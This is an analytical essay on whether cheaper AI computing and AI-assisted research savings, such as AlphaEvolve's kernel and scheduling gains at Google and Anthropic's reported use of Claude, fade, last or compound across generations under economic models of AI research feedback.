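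Business surveys also don't show whether lower prices caused the rise in spending. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The expected increase is about half and came as AI got cheaper, but firms might have planned to spend more even at constant prices.

Comparing different uses of AI doesn't show whether lower prices attract more spending either. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and 17 cents for translation. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, finds that cheaper categories are often used more, though technology questions are both the most expensive category and one of the largest. The study doesn't analyze cause and effect. People who translate text might not behave like programmers if they faced the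 same prices.

### Computing's share of the economy

Epoch AI's 2025 essay covers an even longer period. It argues that better algorithms will increase spending on computing, both in dollars and as a share of the economy, for two reasons.

One is the performance effect, in which a better algorithm improves the results a developer can expect from a training run of any size, making larger runs more worthwhile. This effect occurs only if the method still helps at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek's main innovations do. Training a small model to imitate a larger one, as with DistilBERT, mostly helps more developers catch up.

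The other reason is the substitution effect, in which businesses use cheaper AI in place of other things they pay for, especially labour. If they can swap it in easily, their total spending on AI goes up even though each unit costs less. The elasticity of substitution measures how far buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. A cheaper input takes a larger share of total spending if the elasticity is above one and a smaller share if it is below one.

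As evidence, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms were improving rapidly. So efficiency doesn't always make spending fall, but this doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors' excitement about chatbots, for example, might have caused it, and spending might have grown even faster if each model had needed more computing.

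The essay also offers a counterexample to its own argument. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Americans at first responded by spending more of their income on computers, and computing equipment grew from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6 percent when Epoch AI wrote, even though computers had kept getting cheaper.

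Spending on computers rose in dollar terms even though its share of the economy fell. The US economy nearly tripled in dollar terms over those 25 years, so 0.6 percent of it was roughly 75 percent more money than 1 percent had been in 2000. But spending on computers was no longer growing faster than the rest of the economy. Epoch AI attributes this to market saturation. Someone who already has a smartphone gets little from a second one, however cheap it is.

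AI could follow the same path if most people end up with a chatbot that is good enough for everyday tasks. In that case, halving the computing a model needs would mainly reduce how much computing companies buy. So far, spending has risen instead. The four largest technology companies are expected to invest $720 billion in 2026, equal to more than 2 percent of the US economy, although that figure includes buildings and foreign sites as well as computers.

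Epoch AI expects that demand for AI will not saturate, because AI could take over work that people now do. Wages and benefits make up about 60 percent of the US economy, 100 times the share that went to computing hardware. If AI could do any job, employers would have reason to spend about as much on computing as they now spend on people.

In that kind of market, a ten percent price cut matters for tasks where AI costs slightly more than a person. If a person does a task for $50 and AI does it equally well for $52, the cut brings AI down to $46.80, which gives the employer reason to switch. The cut wouldn't change the employer's choice if AI had cost $5 or $500. A ten percent cut makes AI cheaper than a person only for tasks where it had cost up to 11 percent more, while a 90 percent discount like Luna's would do so for tasks where it had cost up to ten times as much.

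## Savings that AI has already made in AI projects

AI developers use their own models to make AI cheaper to build and run. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. It uses Google's Gemini models to improve code, including some of the code that trains Gemini. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers themselves, but some of it is detailed enough to calculate how much an improvement to one part of a project saves overall.

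### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer starts a search by supplying a working program, marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writing a test that gives each new version a score. The score might be how fast the program runs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt along with their scores.
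2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code. The faster Flash model supplies many ideas, and the more capable Pro model supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The test runs the changed program and scores it. Easy checks come first, so that bad ideas use little computing.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. Language models often suggest code that is wrong or slower than the original, and the automatic test rejects it. AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs such a test, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand.

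The search works better with better models. When the researchers replaced the mix of Gemini models with a single small one, the results on a mathematical problem got significantly worse. A better Gemini should therefore find larger savings, which would make the next Gemini cheaper to train. How much this loop matters depends on the size of the savings.

### What Google has reported

In one search, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and training a model requires a huge number of these multiplications. The kernel splits each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape, so AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the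 other half to test the result. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

Another search dealt with how Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, the spare processor capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking machines that leaves less capacity unused. The researchers developed it in a simulator, tested it on newer data, and then deployed it across all of Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing. The formula had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system.

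This is the strongest of Google's results because the company measured the saving in everyday operation. For scale, 0.7 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for the year is about $1.4 billion. However, the formula balances memory against ordinary processors, so it may save less on the AI chips that account for much of that spending.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine for attention, the step in which a Transformer relates the parts of a text to one another. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup of 32 percent, and the announcement reports up to 32.5 percent. This applies to one setup of one model, and to running the model rather than training it. Neither source reports the effect on the model's total running cost.

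In the last of the 2025 results, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, Google's own AI chip, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software that chip designers normally use at a later stage independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it sooner.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra writing done by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20 percent and helped reduce the storage space used by software by nearly 9 percent. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or for the share of computing recovered.

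### Amdahl's law

A 23 percent improvement became a 1 percent saving because the kernel does only a small part of the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. If an operation takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*

The first term is the work that hasn't changed, and the second is the work that now goes faster.

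We can use the rule to find *f* for Google's kernel. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1 ÷ 1.23, or 81.3 percent, of the time it used to, which saves 18.7 percent. Since that saving came to 1 percent of the total, the kernel must have taken about 1 ÷ 18.7, or 5.3 percent, of Gemini's training time. (If Google meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, the share is 4.3 percent.)

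| Speed of the kernel | Fall in total training time |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times the original | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Instantaneous | 5.3% |

Even if the kernel took no time at all, the saving would be only about 5 percent, so engineers have to improve several parts of the training process to reach ten percent. Each 1 percent saving multiplies the training time by 0.99, so a ten percent saving takes about eleven of them (0.99¹¹ = 0.895). Repeated speedups of this kernel would each save less than the last, because the kernel takes up less of the total each time it improves. A second 23 percent speedup would save 0.8 percent of the original training time, and a third would save 0.7 percent.

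A single 1 percent saving equals about a day and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said they took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. But they were using Gemini 2.0, and a search with today's models might find more savings.

Changing the whole design of a model can save much more than speeding up one operation. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Over three weeks, AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs and found what Klarna's engineers called "deep architectural rewrites". If the pipeline still uses the same machines, each run now needs half as much computing. But Google sells AlphaEvolve and chose which customers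 to feature, and Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention than Gemini's.

### Ceilings and temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why savings like these may not continue. One is that some code is already close to the best it can be. If a kernel runs at half the speed the chip allows, its speed can at most double, however good the model improving it becomes.

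Other methods have far more room for savings. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

The other reason is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two kinds of computing. Each generation of AI makes one kind twice as efficient but can't improve the other.

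| Generation | Computing that AI improves | Other computing | Total | Saving on the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | |
| 1 | $25 million | $50 million | $75 million | 25% |
| 2 | $12.5 million | $50 million | $62.5 million | 17% |
| 3 | $6.3 million | $50 million | $56.3 million | 10% |
| 4 | $3.1 million | $50 million | $53.1 million | 6% |

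The saving shrinks from 25 percent to 6 percent even though AI does equally well in every generation, and the total cost cannot fall below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst a growth spurt. Someone who saw only the first generation might expect costs to keep falling by a quarter each time. A new spurt could begin if AI became able to improve the other half.

They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least where checking is expensive, such as designing new model architectures. AlphaEvolve's results at Google fit this pattern, since timing a kernel is quick but judging a new architecture may take a large training run.

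New chips can also create room for improvement. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes an AI system that writes kernels for the models that choose which ads to show. Meta's hardware changes every 12 to 18 months, and each change makes existing kernels out of date. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write a good kernel for one type of chip. The AI system does it in hours, and its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

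The 17-fold figure is the best case. By Amdahl's law, if a kernel took 5.3 percent of the total time, making it 17 times as fast would cut the total by only 5.0 percent. Meta also has to rewrite its kernels for each new chip, so part of the benefit is avoiding the slowdown that changing chips would otherwise cause.

### Chips, cooling and construction

KernelEvolve may save more by making it easier to switch chips. A data centre can be at least 16 percent cheaper with custom chips than with Nvidia's, but a new chip is of little use without software. The team at Meta explains that if a chip lacks a kernel for even one operation, the company may have to run part of the model on separate machines or delay using the chip. In tests, KernelEvolve produced correct code for 160 operations on each of three types of hardware, including Meta's own chip. If AI-written software lets developers move to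 cheaper chips sooner, the saving applies to most of the cost of a data centre.

There is less evidence of savings in designing and making chips. Infineon, a German chipmaker, told Google that its first experiments with AlphaEvolve were "very positive", but Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give no measurement. Substrate, which is developing chip-making technology, used AlphaEvolve on its lithography simulations, which predict how a pattern will print on a chip. The simulations now run several times faster, and Google DeepMind reports that Substrate can run much larger ones. Larger simulations may lead to better chips, but they are rebound rather than a cut in the simulation bill, and they don't show whether a finished chip costs less.

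The value of a better chip design depends on what it improves. A smaller circuit mainly reduces fabrication costs, which are 3 to 4 percent of a data centre's yearly cost. A circuit that does more calculations each second is worth more, because the owner gets more work from the same servers, building and grid connection.

AI could save little by making cooling more efficient. By the figures given earlier, electricity for cooling and other overheads is less than 0.9 percent of a data centre's yearly cost. Even if AI eliminated the electricity used for cooling, it would save less than a ten percent cut in server prices would.

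Construction leaves more room for savings. The building, its cooling equipment and its grid connection account for about 21 percent of the yearly cost, so AI would have to cut their cost by almost half to lower the total by ten percent. Finishing sooner might be easier. For the site with 100,000 chips described earlier, opening ten weeks early would be worth about as much as saving ten percent on the whole project.

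### Why Anthropic's figures are not savings

Anthropic's figures look much larger than Google's. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing Anthropic's filing to sell shares, reports that Claude now writes 90 percent of its code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

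These figures measure who does the work, but a cost saving means getting the same result for less money. Suppose a company's staff complete 100 projects a year, and then Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26 percent, but the original 100 cost as much as before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made at the company in April 2026 to reduce a type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so they didn't save the company four years of salary.

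When Claude replaces human work, the saving is much smaller than 90 percent. Suppose writing code took a third of researchers' time, and Claude did 90 percent of that work instead. The company would need 30 percent less staff time. If staff make up a third of research costs, those costs would fall by 10 percent, before paying for the computing that Claude uses. That computing could be expensive. According to Reuters, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

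In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company still did not believe its AI research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

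Amdahl's law helps explain how people could feel four times as productive while research as a whole went less than twice as fast. Researchers still choose which experiments to run and judge the results, and the length of a large training run still depends on the speed of the chips. Anthropic also expects that reviewing code will slow progress if people can't check it as quickly as Claude writes it.

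METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to AP (2026). This doesn't contradict Anthropic's August estimate, because METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when it also had less computing, rather than with a company that has no AI help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard for anyone else to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also notes that much of the evidence could be read in more than one way.

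The closest thing to a cost saving in Anthropic's reports is the speedup that each new model achieves on a coding test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

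A 52-fold speedup is a saving of 98 percent, but savings close to that are unlikely in real training runs. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's kernel by hand before AlphaEvolve improved it, whereas the program in the test was inefficient enough that a person could make it four times as fast in a day. Still, the test shows that models got much better at this kind of work within a year, so AlphaEvolve's 2025 results may understate what AI can do now.

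### What the reports leave out

Developers mostly publish their successes. Novikov and colleagues report that, across more than 50 mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. They also describe four successful projects in Google's own computing, but give no success rate for that work. If AlphaEvolve failed on forty other computing projects, each success would have cost far more than it appears to.

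The search also uses computing. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each candidate, and that thousands of suggestions from the models are enough. Testing five thousand candidates at 100 hours each would take 500,000 hours, which would cost $1.2 million at $2.40 an hour, the H100 rental price used earlier. A 1 percent saving would repay that only if it applied to at least $120 million of computing. Unlike most companies, the largest developers spend that much on a single training run.

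Timing a kernel probably takes far less than 100 hours, so Google's search was likely much cheaper than this. The cost matters more for ideas that researchers can test only by training a model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *FrugalEvo* that earlier such systems usually sought the largest gain from a fixed number of attempts, regardless of what each attempt cost. Their system has an expensive model plan the approach and a cheaper one write and refine the code. On ten mathematical and computing tasks, its final answers were at least as good as those of competing systems, and on nine of them it made better use of its budget over the course of the search.

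It is also easy to leave people's time out of the savings calculation. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune a kernel to days, from "several months" in the research paper or "weeks" in the announcement. But someone has to define the problem first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months adjusting their instructions and scoring rules before the system reliably produced valid solutions.

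Finally, engineers might have found some of the savings anyway, as the TPU circuit shows. If Google's engineers would have found an equally good rule for the kernel three months later, AlphaEvolve's contribution was a 1 percent saving for three months, plus the engineers' time it freed for other work. That time could be worth more than the saving if they used it on problems without an automatic test, where AlphaEvolve can't help.

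## When a saving fades, lasts or grows in models of AI research

Developers put part of what they save into research, and that research may find the next saving. Economists have modelled this loop to see whether AI progress could speed up without more chips or staff, and the same models can trace the effect of a ten percent saving from one generation of AI to the next. These models hold the supply of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software, so the saving enters as a single change, 11.1 percent more computing for the same money. This leaves out, for now, the extra revenue and chips that better AI might bring in.

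### A simple series

Suppose each generation of AI passes on a fraction *m* of its gain to the next by helping researchers find better methods. Gains are easiest to work with as natural logarithms, so a gain of 11.1 percent becomes ln 1.111, or 0.105. If *m* is 0.6, the next generation gets 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.063, or 6.5 percent. The two after that get 3.9 and 2.3 percent.

With a permanent price cut, each generation gains another 11.1 percent on top of what carries over from earlier ones. The total gain rises towards 0.105 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.263 in natural logs, or about 30 percent, and levels off there.

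| Generation | One-off saving, *m* = 0.6 | Permanent cut, *m* = 0.6 | One-off saving, *m* = 1.2 | Permanent cut, *m* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 26.1% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 22.9% | 16.4% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 25.8% | 20.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 119% |

When *m* is above one, even a one-off saving on a single site leads to gains that keep growing. When *m* is exactly one, the gain from a one-off saving stays at 11.1 percent forever, and a permanent cut helps as much as a new ten percent cut in every generation.

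This simplified account assumes that *m* stays constant, although the ceilings described in the last section would lower it. It also assumes that each generation starts from scratch apart from what it inherits. Estimating *m* requires a model of how research works, which this account doesn't include.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research advances a technology. Most economic models of AI research start from it, including the one by Cunningham and colleagues:

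d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is its improvement per year, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, doubling *A* doubles the yearly improvement from a given research effort, while if β is one, the improvement doesn't depend on *A*.

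In the simplest case, λ and β both equal one. Suppose a developer whose algorithms have an efficiency of 100 finds a one-off improvement that raises it to 111.1. Its staff then add the same amount each year as they would have otherwise. When efficiency would have reached 300 without the improvement, it is 311.1, so the lead has shrunk to 3.7 percent. At 900, the lead is 1.2 percent. The improvement still adds 11.1, but that is a smaller share of a larger total.

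A permanent increase in research effort has a lasting effect. By the estimate given at the start, 11.1 percent more computing with the same staff means about 7.4 percent more research effort. The developer then adds 7.4 percent more efficiency each year than it otherwise would have, and its algorithms end up 7.4 percent more efficient. But they don't improve at a faster percentage rate. If research effort triples every year, so does efficiency, with or without the price cut.

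The same result holds for other values of λ and β. Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of δ*R*^λ ÷ *A*^β. For that rate to stay steady, *A*^β must rise in proportion to *R*^λ, so one percent more effort eventually raises efficiency by λ/β percent. Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the return to research.

The model so far assumes that people do all the research. Suppose instead that AI helps, and each one percent rise in efficiency adds θ percent to research effort. The total exponent on *A* becomes 1 − β + λθ, which in the simplest case equals θ. If θ is 0.6, a developer with an 11.1 percent lead makes a yearly gain 6.5 percent larger than its rival's. Its percentage lead shrinks, because maintaining it would require a gain 11.1 percent larger. If θ is 1.2, the developer's gain is 13.5 percent larger and its percentage lead grows.

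These percentages are the same as in the simple series, but here they apply to each year's progress rather than to the whole model, because old discoveries stay in use. The lead therefore fades a little more slowly. If efficiency triples in each generation and θ is 0.6, an 11.1 percent lead falls to 7.1, 4.5 and then 2.9 percent.

In general, the loop strength is the return to research multiplied by θ, and the threshold is one. Below the threshold, AI's help increases the effect of a permanent rise in effort but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. With a loop strength of 0.6 and a return to research of one, a permanent 7.4 percent rise in effort eventually makes algorithms about 20 percent more efficient.

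### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by drawing AI research as a diagram in which each arrow is an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add together separate loops that feed the same quantity. One loop runs from efficiency directly back to new improvements and is weak because ideas get harder to find. Another runs from efficiency through more capable models to research. Combining the loops gives a product of three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself only if that product exceeds one.

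The return to research is about one, since by their figures algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The slope mentioned earlier implies that one percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining number is how much research effort each extra point adds, which has to be about 15 percent for 0.065 points to produce one percent more research.

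Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would therefore have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive. To estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. About a year later, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

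At that strength, a one-off saving mostly disappears within a few generations, and a permanent one settles at about two and a half times its initial size on a log scale. But the estimate depends on two very uncertain figures. The paper says the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the gain is in the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. As the last section explained, Anthropic did not believe in August that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

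The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Ho's best guess, described earlier, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or 2.1, which doubles the loop strength.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4× | 0.6 | 1.2 |

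At a feedback strength of 0.3, a permanent ten percent cost cut eventually produces a gain of only about 16 percent. At 1.2, AI research is already past the threshold where it accelerates by itself. It can be below that threshold only if the productivity gain is lower than Anthropic's staff reported or algorithmic progress is slower than Ho's best guess.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would reduce the return. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. They assume this had little effect on the historical growth rate because the share started very small. Nobody outside the company knows how large the share is now.

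An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the value of a point. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.2 times as productive, and all 16 made them four times as productive. Each of the last eight would then have raised productivity by about 16 percent, just above the threshold, compared with an average of 9 percent across all 16. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

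They also cite evidence of a limit. METR, where two of the paper's nine authors work, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. People who work on this problem estimated that a one percent speedup costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. If the easy improvements are gone, a developer that uses a saving on the cost of running AI researchers to buy 11.1 percent more agent time may get almost nothing for it.

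Even a real acceleration might not make models much more useful if AI improved mainly at work that is quick to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster, but the abilities that customers pay for would not.

### Efficiency cannot replace capability

Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to running many copies of a mediocre AI.

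His model divides research into tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, and doing one of them better also counts as efficiency. The model includes only the computing that the developer uses to run AI researchers, so it leaves out training runs and experiments.

Progress speeds up by itself only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI's share of the work becomes very cheap, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them, so there is less AI labour for each.

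A ten percent saving on computing acts on the efficiency side, because the developer gets 11.1 percent more AI labour for its money. Suppose a developer has AI labour equal to ten times its human staff, but AI can do only half the tasks. Under Tadepalli's equation and his central estimate of how easily one task can make up for another, research output is 4.3 times what the people could produce alone, and the saving raises it by only 1.9 percent. If AI could do 60 percent of the tasks instead of 50, output would be 37 percent higher with the same chips. With AI limited to half the tasks, even unlimited computing could not raise output above 5.9 times the human level.

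### Two returns and a near tie

Tadepalli calculates a return for each side, and each return must exceed one. The efficiency return is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research staff, both on a natural-log scale. His pooled estimate of efficiency growth is about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on that scale. Staff at leading developers have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86, so the return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

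The capability return takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from more training computing. He then uses the human completion times of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond a given length. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

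Both central estimates are above one, but the 95 percent intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy historical data.

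His more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning everything else would remove 24 percent. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

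The four estimates behind the efficiency rate range from 9 percent to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and the highest is the only one that measures the cost of running models. Tadepalli would have found a return of 0.1 using the lowest alone and 1.36 using the highest alone. The capability estimate is also weak on long tasks, where it relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

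Neither condition includes the number of chips, so a ten percent saving on computing, even a permanent one, gives a developer more AI labour without making self-sustaining acceleration more likely. If the conditions already hold, the saving can make the acceleration happen sooner.

A ten percent saving matters much more when it recurs because research keeps finding better methods. One such saving a year is worth 0.105 on the log scale. If the same research effort had produced one more each year, the efficiency return would have been 1.19 instead of 1.07, and with one fewer it would have been 0.95, below the threshold of one. The uncertainty in the data is much larger than either change, but a recurring ten percent saving could determine the outcome if the true return is as close to one as Tadepalli's estimate.

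### If AI did all the research

Some models start later, when AI can do every research task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the second and third take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

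Suppose computing is ten percent cheaper from the start, so the developer can run 1.11 researchers for the same money. Every doubling then takes ten percent less time. The eight months become 7.2, which saves about three and a half weeks. In the fading case, the doublings still get longer, taking 1.8, 2.7 and 4.05 months. Whether progress fades depends on how many more papers each doubling needs than the last, and the saving doesn't change that.

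A saving lasts if each doubling of software takes twice as many papers as the one before, fades if it takes more, and grows if it takes fewer. Forethought expresses this as a return to research, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. The estimates it collects are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It then adjusts upwards for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways to use a finished model, and reaches a best guess of roughly 1 to 4.

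That range comes from years when researchers also had more chips every year. Forethought lowers it to 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. Progress could still be fast for a while at the lower end. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses similar central estimates of the return, from 1.2 to 1.9, based on three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

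Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles, including a shortage of computing for experiments, too little data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take three months or more. They also think that today's productivity gains are below the threshold. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their view is not independent support for the 0.6 estimate.

### How long each round takes

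Forethought's eight-month limit depends on each round of improvement taking less time than the last, without end. Ord (2026) examines that assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so a small gain starts producing further gains at once. But a real developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

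If the generation time is constant, AI can improve only a limited number of times by any given date, so it cannot approach infinity in a finite time, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. In the simple series where *m* is 1.2, a one-off ten percent saving becomes a 57-fold advantage after 20 more generations.

Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes ten percent less time than the last. Infinitely many rounds would then take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or ten years. But if no round can take less than a month, rounds stop getting shorter after about 24 of them, a little over nine years in.

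Ord expects some floor of this kind. He thinks growth will probably speed up at first as AI's help shortens the loop, settle at a high but steady rate once the loop can get no shorter, and later slow as AI approaches other limits. A one-time saving that makes every round ten percent shorter lets a developer fit 11.1 rounds into the time that ten used to take. Progress would keep accelerating only if the rounds kept getting shorter or brought larger and larger improvements.

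Ord gives no estimate of the return to research, and his theory makes existing estimates harder to use. Increasing returns over a few years don't show that growth will continue to any particular limit, because that depends on how the loop behaves later.

Ord also points out that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in intelligence. He sees them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a growing supply of AI labour is not enough. They disagree mainly because the efficiency models Ord discusses assume AI can already do all the research, while in Tadepalli's model some tasks always need people.

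### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 0.6 and 1.9 look far apart partly because they measure different things. The 0.6 is the strength of the whole loop when AI does some of the research, while the 1.9 is only the return to research. If AI did all the research, its labour would rise in proportion to its efficiency, θ would be one, and the loop strength would equal the return. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at one, so by their figures full automation alone would raise the loop strength from 0.6 to the threshold of one.

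The return can also be used to value a permanent saving. The last column of the table shows how much 7.4 percent more research effort would eventually raise efficiency, before counting any help from AI.

| Source | Return to research | Eventual rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, fixed chips | 0.5–2 | 4–15% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 7% |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 8% (3–20%) |
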